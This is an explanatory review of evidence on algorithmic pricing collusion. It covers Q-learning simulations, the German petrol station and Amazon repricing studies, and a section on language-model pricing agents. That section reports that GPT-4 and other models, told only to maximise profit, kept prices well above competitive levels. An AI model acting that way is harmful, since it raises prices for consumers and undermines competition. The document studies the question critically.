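# Unintended coordination among deployed pricing, bidding and trading algorithms: the field evidence

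## What would count as unintended coordination

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or adjust what a seller charges. Airlines and hotels have done this for decades, and online shops, petrol stations and landlords now do it too. Similar programs bid for advertising space and trade on financial exchanges. For the firms that buy it, the software mostly does an old job faster. Since about 2015, however, economists and competition authorities have worried that when several rivals in a market use software to set prices, those prices may settle above the competitive level, even though nobody agreed to that or asked for it. This is usually called algorithmic collusion.

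Unintended coordination fits badly with US law. For well over a century, the law has banned backroom deals on the assumption that fair prices would follow, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts, but a program that arrives at high prices by trial and error makes no such deal. Unintended coordination is also hard to observe. A high price on its own proves very little, because a secret agreement and two programs with no contact can produce the same price.

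### The arithmetic of undercutting

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. Every month 100 buyers arrive, each willing to pay up to 20, and they buy from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, half buy from each.

If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 units and earns 500 a month. If one cuts its price to 19, all 100 buyers choose it, and it earns 900 a month until the rival responds. The rival then has a reason to try 18, and the cuts continue until the price is at 10 or a cent above it, where a further cut would lose money. This end point is the competitive benchmark, which economists also call the Bertrand or Nash price. It is the price that would hold if each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's current price. Any higher price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

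Whether the slide ever starts depends on how fast the rival responds. Suppose the rival simply matches the price of 19 and stays there. If that takes a month, the seller who cut first earns an extra 400 in the first month and then 450 a month instead of 500. It takes eight months for the lower profits to cancel the gain, so a seller who is short of cash, or who expects the market to change by then, may well cut. If the rival's software matches within a minute, and buyers arrive evenly through the month, the extra profit is about 0.01 and is gone eight minutes later. Cutting is then pointless, so both sellers stay at 20 without communicating.

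This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to respond if it undercuts them. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines it slightly more broadly, as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits even without an explicit agreement.

Slow sellers can also sustain the high price if they respond to a cut more harshly than by matching it. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of next month's profit. If the rival responds to any cut by charging 10 forever, staying at 20 is worth 500/(1 − δ) and cutting to 19 is worth 900 once, so staying is at least as profitable when δ is at least 4/9. Cutting by only a cent brings in almost 1,000, which raises the threshold to the textbook figure of one half. Nilssen's lecture slides, *Strategic Competition*, show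 that doubling the time between price changes raises it to about 0.71, so sellers in slower markets must be more patient. Software shortens that time, which is why the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) lists transparency and frequent interaction among the ways algorithms could make markets more prone to collusion.

The example assumes identical products, so the competitive benchmark equals cost and any markup looks suspicious. But sellers of different products keep a markup even when they compete as hard as they can. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market where competitive prices are about 47 percent above cost. They could calculate that figure because they had written the demand function themselves. Field researchers typically lack the cost and demand data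 to do so, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in their review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. They have to use indirect methods instead. Some track the margin, meaning the retail price less the wholesale cost, before and after adoption, the moment a firm hands its pricing to an algorithm (which outsiders often have to infer). Others run a conduct test, a statistical comparison of whether prices better fit a model of competing firms or one of firms maximising joint profit.

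### Four routes to the same price

Even a solid finding that prices are supracompetitive leaves open who or what coordinated them. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a guidance post from Britain's competition regulator, takes up four scenarios from the scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. Here they are for the two sellers at 20:

1. People agree and software carries it out. The sellers settle on 20 between themselves and set their programs to stick to it. The CMA caught two poster sellers on Amazon doing roughly this in 2016.
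2. Rivals use shared pricing software, one vendor's program that several competitors run and that may pool their data. The sellers never speak, but the program recommending 20 to one of them is also recommending 20 to the other.
3. Fixed rules react to one another. Each seller runs a rule-based repricer, software that changes a price by a fixed rule without learning anything. If both rules read "charge 20, but match any lower price at once", the price stays at 20.
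4. Independent learners find the outcome themselves. An independent learner adjusts its own prices from experience and has no link to the software of rivals. Its owner has told it to make money and nothing else.

Only coordination among independent learners is emergent in the strict sense. With an agreement, people chose the price. With shared software, somebody built the connection between the two sellers, even if nobody chose the resulting price. With independent learners, nobody chose the price of 20 or wrote the response that makes undercutting pointless, and the programs' only contact is through the prices they post.

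Fixed rules are the borderline case. A shopkeeper may adopt a matching rule just to avoid being undersold, without knowing what the competitor runs, so that nobody planned the price of 20. But the shopkeeper did write the retaliation into the rule, and another might choose the same rule because it discourages price cuts. Prices alone don't show which motive lay behind the rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues also find in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* that simple rules can raise prices with up to five sellers, where learning algorithms on their own typically fail to collude.

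Rules can also produce prices that look neither high nor competitive. If both sellers follow the rule "one unit below the rival", the price falls from 20 towards cost. Eventually one seller jumps back up, the other follows, and the undercutting starts again. This repeating pattern of small undercuts followed by a jump is called a price cycle, or Edgeworth cycle. A cycle that steps from 20 down to 11 averages 15.5, well above the benchmark, though neither seller holds a high price for long. Some sellers plan the jump by using a resetting strategy, a repricing rule that undercuts down to a floor and then raises the price. They hope that rivals will follow the increase. A cycle in the data may therefore be a price war or an attempt to end one.

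### What the simulations showed

The expectation that independent learners would end up colluding comes mostly from experiments by Calvano and his co-authors, who used Q-learning, a standard and fairly old method. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the immediate and future profit from charging each possible price in each situation it could face. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged towards the result it got. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random.

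Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. Each program remembered only the previous round's prices and tried random prices less often over time. They let each pair play until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times for every setting. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 100 percent is what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. In the example above, a shared price of 18 would score 80 percent. The programs reached 70 to 90 percent.

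The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a cut, scored little more than the coarse grid of prices would produce by itself, and the score fell to about 16 percent for fairly short-sighted programs. These results are consistent with tacit collusion, in which high prices disappear when retaliation becomes impossible or irrelevant.

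About 64 percent of the pairs of programs settled on a steady price, and the rest ended in cycles, usually between two pairs of prices. The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, and the programs had the most trouble when a competitor entered and left at random. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original code into another programming language and got the same range of profit gains and the same short price wars. This replication rules out an error in the original code but doesn't make the simulated market more realistic.

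The obvious difficulty is how long the programs take to settle. With mid-range settings they needed 850,000 rounds, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Prices begin to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in advance, but the training carries over badly to new opponents. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered much faster than it had first built up.

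### Collusion or failed learning?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, think the alarm is premature. In their analysis, Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. Rivals must also commit to the same algorithm, with the same start time, settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative pricing rule would earn more. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software to that degree.

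A related objection is that high prices may come from too little experimentation. Two programs can stay at 20 because neither has tried 19 often enough to discover that it earns more. Neither program is deterring the other from undercutting, and the first to experiment properly would break the pattern. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and co-authors in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not collude, and a result by Lambin in which high prices appeared even though the programs had no record of past prices to react to. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyzes a version of this mathematically for sellers who estimate demand while ignoring their rivals' prices. If such sellers stop experimenting too soon, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level. If they keep experimenting, prices go to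 the competitive level, and a seller who tracks rivals earns more than one who does not.

The forced price cut is hard to explain as failed learning, so Calvano and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument within their own set-up. The critics are more convincing when they doubt that firms would ever recreate that set-up, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Researchers studying a real market cannot tell the two explanations apart from the level of prices, but they can from what happens after a firm cuts its price. Because buyers pay the same either way, some researchers use a broader definition that counts any supracompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce without human design.

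### Language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses that broad definition and replaces the Q-learning programs with GPT-4. A language model is already trained, so the objection about time mostly no longer applies. Two copies set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

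Fish and colleagues tried two instruction texts, with 21 runs each, and prices ended up above the competitive level under both. The text that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to the monopoly level, while the one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. The main pattern also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

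*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether this depends on the model, using four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four providers. Markets with only Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the available monopoly gain, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets captured none because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Mixing models did not reliably lower the gain, although it was close to zero in the market with one seller using each model.

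Lee's records also complicate the explanation that sellers keep prices high by punishing undercutting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell for about thirty rounds and then mostly stopped changing. After that, these two models answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. This looks more like a price decline that stopped early than a price defended by threats. Fish and colleagues did find responses to a rival's price that lasted several rounds, so the mechanism may well differ between models and set-ups. Two shops that use the same company's language model are also hard to classify, because they are independent in one sense but share software. Wu and Zeevi cite a 2026 model by Cao and Hu in which that common source is enough on its own to raise prices.

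All of these results come from simulated markets with a handful of sellers and, in most versions, constant demand. Field studies are few. In March 2026 the CMA counted "a few real-world, empirical studies" and named two, one of German petrol stations and one of repricing on Amazon. Wu and Zeevi cite the same two in October 2026 and call the evidence sparse. Lee, writing that same month, calls it substantial, but as evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices, and Lee's supporting list includes work on firms that merely reprice faster than their rivals. There is much less evidence that independent learners coordinated by themselves.

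## Petrol stations: inferring from public prices who adopted an algorithm

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins at German petrol stations after pricing software reached the country in 2017. The researchers concluded that margins rose only at stations with competitors, and that in markets with two or three stations they rose only if every station had adopted the software. If margins rise only when programs face each other, the programs are probably competing less, whereas a rise wherever the software ran might only mean that it predicts demand well.

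The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from prices, and everything else in the study depends on that inference. The numbers changed as the paper went through several versions. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) set out the method in detail in a January draft, and Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, summarised the final version in an article with the same title.

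### A price record for every station

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change within one minute to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The new price then goes out to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but rival stations can watch the same feed.

The researchers used prices from 16,027 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. They took the most common grade of petrol, averaged each station's weekday price between 7 am and 9 pm, and subtracted tax and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas. The average price was 1.36 euros a litre, which left a margin of 8.3 cents. The data include no sales volumes, so the researchers tracked changes in margins and did not calculate a competitive benchmark.

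Much less is known about the software. The main evidence for its arrival is the December 2017 issue of *Tankstop*, a German trade magazine, which reported that station operators had been able to buy a program from the Danish company a2i Systems since that summer. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with the German brands Orlen and HEM. But a2i told the researchers that, despite what its advertisements claimed, it had never been active in Germany. They put this in a footnote, and Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, still describes a2i's software as "widely adopted in Germany". Other vendors may well have sold similar programs there, but they keep their customer lists secret. The same four researchers write in a companion paper, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), that algorithmic pricing was "supposedly introduced"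 in 2017.

### Finding the switch in the prices

A station that starts using a pricing algorithm should behave differently, and the vendors' advertising gives some idea how. In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues chose three markers of adoption: how many times a day a station changes its price, how large the changes are on average, and how soon it changes its price after its nearest rival does. A rival is a station of another brand within one kilometre.

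For each station and marker, they looked for a structural break, a lasting change in the statistical pattern of a series. They used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which splits the weekly series at each possible week and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one, after allowing for the price of crude oil. The week with the largest improvement is the best candidate for a break. The test skips the first and last 15 percent of the period, where one side of the split would contain too little data.

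A break in one marker is weak evidence that a station adopted an algorithm. Of about 13,000 stations with enough data, 99 percent had a statistically significant break in the number of daily price changes, and around 90 percent had one in each of the other two markers. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had their best-candidate breaks within four weeks of each other. They identified 3,323 adopters, and over half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the software went on sale according to *Tankstop*.

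The stations' behaviour changed, but fairly modestly. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in response time went from a little over an hour to 54 minutes, which is still slow for software that is supposed to react to rivals at once.

Some of the 3,323 stations counted as adopters may not have adopted an algorithm, because some pairs of breaks will coincide by chance. A break could be placed in any of roughly 110 weeks, and two weeks picked at random from that range lie within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. The breaks in the number and the size of price changes coincided at 2,465 stations, or 19 percent of those tested. Chance can't explain all of these matches, but it could explain a good part of them. Any other change to a brand's pricing routine in mid-2017 would also look like adoption.

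A station might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a neighbour that had adopted. The researchers reply that this cannot happen often, because in about 390 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only one was ever classified as an adopter. They also repeated the analysis without the 30 or so postcodes where both stations were classified as adopters in the same month, and the results hardly changed.

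According to Clark and Ershov, the final version uses four markers: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to competitors, and how strongly prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. It no longer uses the size of price changes. In the 2021 version, about three quarters of the adopters had qualified through a joint break in the number and size of price changes, so the two versions probably classify many stations differently. The main results held despite this large change, which makes them more credible.

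The introduction to the 2021 draft gives the share of adopters as "approximately 30%", but 3,323 out of 16,027 stations is 21 percent. Much of the apparent drop to about 20 percent in the final version may therefore not be real.

### Why the study needs an instrument

Knowing who adopted would not be enough to measure the effect. A manager might buy the software because a price war has broken out nearby, and a before-and-after comparison would then wrongly attribute to the software a fall in margin that had already begun. Or well-run stations might adopt first, and their margins would have risen anyway. Adopters in the German data did differ from other stations from the start. They had more competitors and were in more densely populated areas.

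The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but has no other influence on the station's margin. The researchers used adoption by the rest of the brand. A head office can negotiate with a vendor, train staff and pay for part of the equipment, and because it decides for many stations at once, local conditions at any one of them should not affect its decision. Head offices do not announce these decisions either, so the researchers used a proxy, the share of the brand's other stations that had already qualified as adopters. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of being an adopter rose by about 6.5 points. The estimate of the effect on margins then uses only the part of adoption that this share predicts.

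The result depends heavily on this step. In the 2021 draft, a plain regression compares stations before and after adoption, with controls for location, season and weather, and the estimated effect on margins is zero to the nearest tenth of a cent. With the instrument, the estimate is 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. The researchers think the plain comparison hides a real effect, for the reasons just given. They may be right, but a reader who distrusts the instrument has very little other evidence of an effect.

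The main reason to distrust it is that head offices do more than support software. If a brand tells its stations to change prices more often and accept fewer price wars, the markers used to infer adoption will show a break, and the brand's share of "adopters" and its margins will both rise, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Brands in this market had changed their pricing shortly before. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders that its stations would each match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Around the same time, Shell and Aral, the two dominant brands, began raising prices around midday, and smaller brands followed.

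To check for this, the researchers excluded every market that contained a Shell station and found an effect of 0.9 cents. Without Aral stations, the effect was 0.6 cents. In a placebo test, they replaced the share of adopters in the station's own brand with the share in a different brand and found no effect. These checks make it unlikely that a single brand or a nationwide trend produced the result. They do not rule out that several brands changed their pricing policies when they bought software, or instead of buying it.

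It is also a little odd that so few stations followed their head office. At the end of 2018, no more than 40 percent of the stations in any of the five largest brands were adopters. The researchers point to the similarly slow spread of electronic payment at petrol stations in Ontario, where none of the five biggest brands had it at half of their stations eight years after it first appeared. Equipment is expensive, and owners who run their own stations may put off paying for it.

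As a further check, the researchers replaced the brand share with the speed and reliability of local broadband, which cloud software needs. The effect was again positive, but at 5.1 cents a litre it was more than six times as large and over half the average margin. They call the two results qualitatively similar and note that broadband affects adoption less. The gap is still hard to explain if both instruments isolate the same effect.

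The 2021 draft also describes its estimates as lower bounds, because the break test will have missed some adopters. Missing adopters would bias the plain comparison downward, but it tends to bias the instrumental-variable estimate upward. That estimate is the extra margin associated with brand support divided by the extra adoption associated with it. Suppose support leads 20 stations in 100 to adopt and each gains 1 cent, which raises the average margin across all 100 by 0.2 cents. If the test detects only 10 of the 20, dividing 0.2 by 0.1 gives a gain of 2 cents per adopter, twice the true figure.

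### Margins by type of market

The reported effect changed between versions. In July 2020, Assad and colleagues reported an average gain of 12 percent. A September draft and a Queen's University working paper listed under Assad alone both reported 9 percent. The most recent figure comes from MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a webinar by Ershov.

| Version | Average margin gain from adoption | Margin gain where all stations adopt | Markets in the last column |
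|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 | 12% | nearly 30% | two stations |
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 | 9% | 28% | two stations |
| Assad and colleagues, January 2021 | 9% | 38% | two stations |
| Clark and Ershov, June 2023, on the final version | about 15% | almost 40% | two or three stations |
| MSI, July 2024 | not given | 30% | two or three stations |

In every version of the paper that compares partial and full adoption, partial adoption had no effect on margins and full adoption raised them a lot. The size of the increase is less certain. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station postcodes rose by 3.2 cents when both stations had adopted, but that estimate is based on about 100 postcodes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or from 10 to 66 percent of the normal margin.

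The estimated gain also depends on how an adopter is defined. When the researchers required the two breaks to fall within two weeks, the gain was 5.9 cents. When they used only the number and size of price changes, it was 8.4 cents, which would mean that margins doubled. The strictest rule required breaks in both petrol and diesel prices and left about 30 postcodes with two adopters. Under that rule, the gain was 2.8 cents and no longer statistically significant.

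The instrument for these markets combines the adoption shares of the two brands, so it is high only where both brands have high adoption. If such brands had both decided to compete less for reasons unrelated to software, the effect would appear in the same postcodes.

The finding on partial adoption helps exclude one alternative explanation. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices rise without collusion because one firm can react faster than another. That effect should be largest in postcodes where an algorithm sets one station's prices and a person sets the other's. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in those postcodes, either for the market as a whole or for the station that had not adopted an algorithm.

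The comparison between stations with and without competitors is less convincing than it first appears. In the 2021 draft, adopters with a competitor in their postcode gained 0.9 cents and adopters without one gained 0.3. But the confidence interval for the lone stations runs from a loss of 0.7 cents to a gain of 1.3, so it includes both zero and the 0.9 cents that the others gained. According to the published abstract, adoption raised margins "only for nonmonopoly stations", while Clark and Ershov write of a much stronger effect where there are competitors. The lone stations' highest prices fell by 1.2 cents after adoption, which is a clearer result and favoured drivers.

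Postcodes are also a crude way to define a market. A station that is alone in its postcode may have a competitor just over the boundary, and the average distance from a station to its nearest competitor is only 1.4 kilometres. When the researchers drew a one-kilometre circle around each station, adopters with nobody else in the circle gained 0.7 cents and the others 0.9, so most of the contrast disappeared. They argue that the circle is too small, because it classes 6,072 stations as local monopolists, compared with 2,323 by postcode, and many of the extra ones have a competitor 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. This seems reasonable, especially in the countryside. The result for pairs of stations held up better, with a gain of 3.4 cents where both had adopted.

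### Did the programs learn?

If software did raise margins where all stations used it, the cause could be fixed rules, competing stations using the same vendor's program, or programs that learned independently. Assad and colleagues argue for learning, mainly because of the timing. In the 2021 draft, margins in postcodes with two adopters were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5 percent level, so the researchers conclude that margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted. They argue that if the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete, margins would have been high from the beginning and might then have fallen.

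The figures look more like a gradual climb than a year without change followed by a jump. A gain of 1.2 cents is already 14 percent of the normal margin. The estimate for the period after the first year is very imprecise, with an interval from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents, because the data end in 2018 and few markets had been fully automated for long by then. The climb is evidence against the explanation that the programs were simply bad at competing, but it does not show when they learned to collude.

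The researchers also see a match with the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, where profits barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds. That many rounds would take at least a year if each lasted a few minutes. But a German station with a break in its pricing changed its price about nine times a day, or about 3,300 times a year. At one round per price change, 500,000 rounds would take about 150 years. A commercial program may well learn faster, but then the simulations give no particular reason to expect a one-year delay.

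How stations responded to each other's prices is better evidence. When two competing stations had both adopted an algorithm, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. There was no such rise for price increases. The average price difference between the two stations did not change, which suggests that both raised their prices by similar amounts. This behaviour resembles that of the two fast-matching sellers who stayed at 20.

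The more expensive station in each pair also seems to have stopped undercutting the cheaper one after both adopted. In markets without adopters, the more expensive station undercut its rival on about 10 percent of days, so the estimated fall of 13 percentage points cannot be literally true. The estimate is also only weakly significant. Undercutting may well have become less common, but the data cannot show by how much.

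The faster responses are partly a product of the method. Response time is one of the markers used to identify adopters, so the method tends to select stations that had started to respond faster. It does not favour stations that respond faster to cuts than to increases, so that difference is more informative. However, a fixed matching rule would also produce that difference, and would do so from the first day. Responses to cuts became more frequent by 6 percentage points in the first six months, and the increase reached 23 points after a year. A fixed rule would not explain that growth unless owners kept adjusting it.

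In their summary of the final version, Clark and Ershov keep the finding about price cuts and compare it to punishment or price-matching strategies, but they don't mention the delay of about a year or the decline in undercutting. The abstract of the published article describes the result only as "a significant effect on competition".

The technical description of a2i's program gives little support to the learning account, even if the company did sell in Germany. The program collects data on prices, sales, traffic and weather, trains a neural network on the data to predict outcomes, and sets prices to meet the owner's goals. Its designers do not mention experimenting with prices, and Assad and colleagues judge the method to be closer to passive learning, in which a program adapts to what rivals have done. They cite a 1990 result by Milgrom and Roberts that sellers who learn this way and choose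 only the best price for the moment cannot arrive at collusion.

The researchers reply that a program which plans a series of prices could still weaken competition, because it quickly detects and responds to price cuts in a market where every price is public. This is plausible, but the cause would then be speed, and the program need not have learned to collude on its own.

### One vendor or two?

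The study also cannot show whether the two stations in a pair used different programs. A literature review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), noted this gap and rated the evidence as "weak positive". If both stations bought from the same vendor, this would be a case of shared pricing software, a possibility Clark and Ershov raise themselves. Harrington cites the study when discussing what happens if a third party designs the pricing rule, so the same result is used as evidence for two different routes to high prices.

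Comparing partial with full adoption cannot distinguish coordination through a shared program from coordination between independent learning algorithms, because both require two stations that each use an algorithm. The researchers asked competition authorities to carry out a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show who bought what from whom. Authorities in Canada and Brazil have since investigated such software.

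No one has clearly repeated the analysis. The IDEAS database of economics papers lists dozens of works that cite the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, but as of June 2026 none had a title indicating a replication or a critical comment. The German prices are public, so another team could test how far the results depend on the choice of markers.

### Petrol stations that coordinated without software

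People who set petrol prices have also coordinated without algorithms. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), studied 15 years of prices from every station in the Australian city of Perth, where a public website shows each station's prices. Over about three years, the dominant chains, led by BP, used their own prices to show rivals a simple routine in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by about two cents a day. The others gradually joined in, and margins rose. Byrne, Leslie and Ware (2015), in *How do Consumers Respond to Gasoline Price Cycles?*, likewise describe coordinated pricing strategies behind the price cycles at stations in Ontario.

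Assad and colleagues treat the Perth study as support for their interpretation, since German margins rose by a similar amount and also took time to do so. They add that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s and a Canadian bread cartel took a long time to raise prices. But people ran all of these schemes, so a slow rise in margins is a sign of coordination in general and is little evidence that a program did the learning. Pricing managers at the German brands could see the same public prices that the software used, and they too had a year or more to find out that price cuts were no longer profitable.

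In Perth, the price record showed how coordination came about, because BP's experiments and its rivals' responses were visible day by day and everybody knew which company had set each price. The German study has equally good price data but cannot link any price to a particular program. It gives fairly good evidence that competition weakened in some local markets after stations changed how they set prices, but much weaker evidence that algorithms learning independently were responsible.

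## Inside a repricing company's records on Amazon

For Amazon, unlike Germany, there are data linking prices to the programs that set them. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* uses the internal records of a company that sets prices for independent sellers on the site. The records give the day each seller switched the software on and the rule it then followed. Assad and colleagues had to infer the date and never saw the rule. Researchers who work from public prices, such as Chen, Mislove and Wilson in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, face the same problem.

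Between August 2018 and March 2020 the company received about 1.33 billion price notifications, covering 859,823 products and 159,112 merchants. It also had its clients' sales figures and, where clients had reported them, unit costs. It did not know what rules the other merchants used, so Musolff could observe their behavior only through their prices.

### The Buy Box and the notification feed

Amazon lists all offers of the same product on a single page. About 83 percent of purchases go through the Buy Box, the default offer a customer gets by clicking "Add to Cart". Amazon keeps secret how it chooses that offer. Its *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* calls for good prices, availability and delivery speed, but price matters most. Musolff estimates that a seller loses more than half its demand when a rival undercuts it by 1 percent.

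Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes an experiment with Calvano and two other economists, who opened two seller accounts on an unnamed online marketplace. The cheapest seller almost always held the featured position, so undercutting by even a cent can be enough to win it. Sellers with equal prices split the position about evenly. These rules are very close to those in the earlier example of the two sellers, so undercutting should bring prices down to roughly cost.

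Amazon also supplies the information that sellers need to undercut each other quickly. According to *Notification Type Values*, Amazon sends a message whenever one of the 20 cheapest offers on a product changes, including shipping, or when the Buy Box winner or price changes. Only merchants who sell that product can receive the message. The repricing software reads the rivals' prices, applies the seller's rule and sends Amazon a new price. The new price triggers a message to the rivals, whose software does the same. Amazon has since replaced the notification service that merchants used during the study period, but the older service reported the same kinds of change.

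Messages reached the repricing company within seconds. The median price in its data lasted 17 minutes, compared with between 1.5 and 15 months in physical shops. Much of this short duration is due to a minority of very active offers, since the typical offer changed price only about once a day. The median change was two cents, and 78 percent of changes were cuts.

### Undercutting and resetting

Sellers used two main types of rule, both of which undercut competitors until the price reaches a floor the seller has chosen. An undercutting rule then keeps the price at the floor, while a resetting rule raises it to a ceiling. Some resetting rules instead raise the price at a fixed time, often at night, when a high price loses few sales.

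Musolff checked the menus of the leading repricing companies. All of them offered undercutting, and most offered resetting. Informed's "Smart Price Reset" raises the price during the hours with the fewest past sales "in order to help drive prices up". SellerSnap illustrates its "Yo-Yo" rule with a price that goes to the maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

Resetting works because an undercutting rule also follows prices upwards. Suppose the two sellers' prices in the earlier example have fallen from 20 to 11, and one seller goes back to 20. The other seller's software is set to price one unit below its rival, so it moves from 11 to 19. That seller chose the rule to win sales and may not know that it helps restore the old price.

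The price of a running shoe sold by both Amazon and an independent client of the repricing company followed a cycle of this kind. Amazon won the Buy Box whenever the prices were equal, so it only matched the other seller's price, while the other seller had to undercut Amazon to win it. Amazon took an average of 247 seconds to react, and the independent seller took 197. The price fell by about ten cents before Amazon raised its price and the other seller followed. A full cycle took 1.67 hours, and the independent seller held the Buy Box 52 percent of the time.

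At the average price over the cycle, the independent seller made $34.21 a pair after paying for the shoe and Amazon's fees, a margin of 35 percent. That puts the price at about $98, so the cycle moved it by only a tenth of a percent, too little to matter much to buyers. Surprisingly, the two sellers' prices stayed far above cost even though the shoes were identical and each seller could respond to the other's price in about four minutes.

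The example doesn't prove that the cycle produced the margin. Nobody knows what the two would have charged without it, and Amazon's program led each increase, so its rule is not in the records. The margin was also unusually high compared with the median of 18.6 percent across 3.3 million sales with known costs.

### Prices after sellers switched the software on

Most sellers who adopted the software began by undercutting. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that adopters cut their prices by 16.93 percent and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. These figures come from an event study, which compares each offer with itself before and after activation and removes the average movement of all offers on the same date. Musolff's estimates for 27,314 offers, converted here from logarithms into percentages, show how the effect built up:

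| Days after activation | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of Buy Box time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9% | no change | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −8.8% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
| 15 | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −13.7% | −6.0% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −15.4% | −9.1% | +9.1 points |

A 2023 draft of the paper concluded that adoption did not affect market prices. It used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at activation, with windows of 5 to 19 days on either side. Across 14,842 offers from 121 merchants, the seller's own price fell immediately by about 5 percent and the Buy Box price did not change, which agrees with the first row of the table. The draft's charts of a longer period also showed the Buy Box price falling for two months, but the windows for its main estimates were too short to detect this. Most of the disagreement between the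 two versions comes from how long after activation they measure prices.

The immediate fall in the seller's own price is more certain than the 9.67 percent fall in the market, which was measured over a longer period. Prices were flat in the weeks before activation, which suggests they were not already falling. But Musolff could follow most offers for much longer after activation than before it, and the short period of earlier data might not reveal a slow decline in the prices of some products, caused perhaps by the products ageing.

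It is also unclear whether the software raised its users' profits. In the draft, profits rose by more than a third on activation but had returned to their original level six weeks later. In the published appendix, sales and profits fell after activation for the 4,035 offers with sales and cost data. Their prices also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Musolff warns that these offers are not typical, because sellers who report their costs tend to be more sophisticated.

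### Prices after sellers began to reset

Resetting, by contrast, raised prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that when a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted it, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A serious competitor is, roughly, one that does not usually charge much more than that seller. The increase took months, with the Buy Box price about 3 percent higher after 30 days and 8 percent higher after 90. When more crowded markets were included, the effect on competitors' prices was weaker and less clear, probably because many of the extra sellers did not use repricers and so did not follow the increase.

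As with the petrol stations, the timing of adoption could mislead, because sellers might start resetting at the bottom of a price war, just before prices would have recovered anyway. The 2023 draft has a good test for this, because the company's system sometimes became overloaded and skipped increases that sellers had scheduled. The overload came mostly from activity on unrelated products, so which increases went through was close to random.

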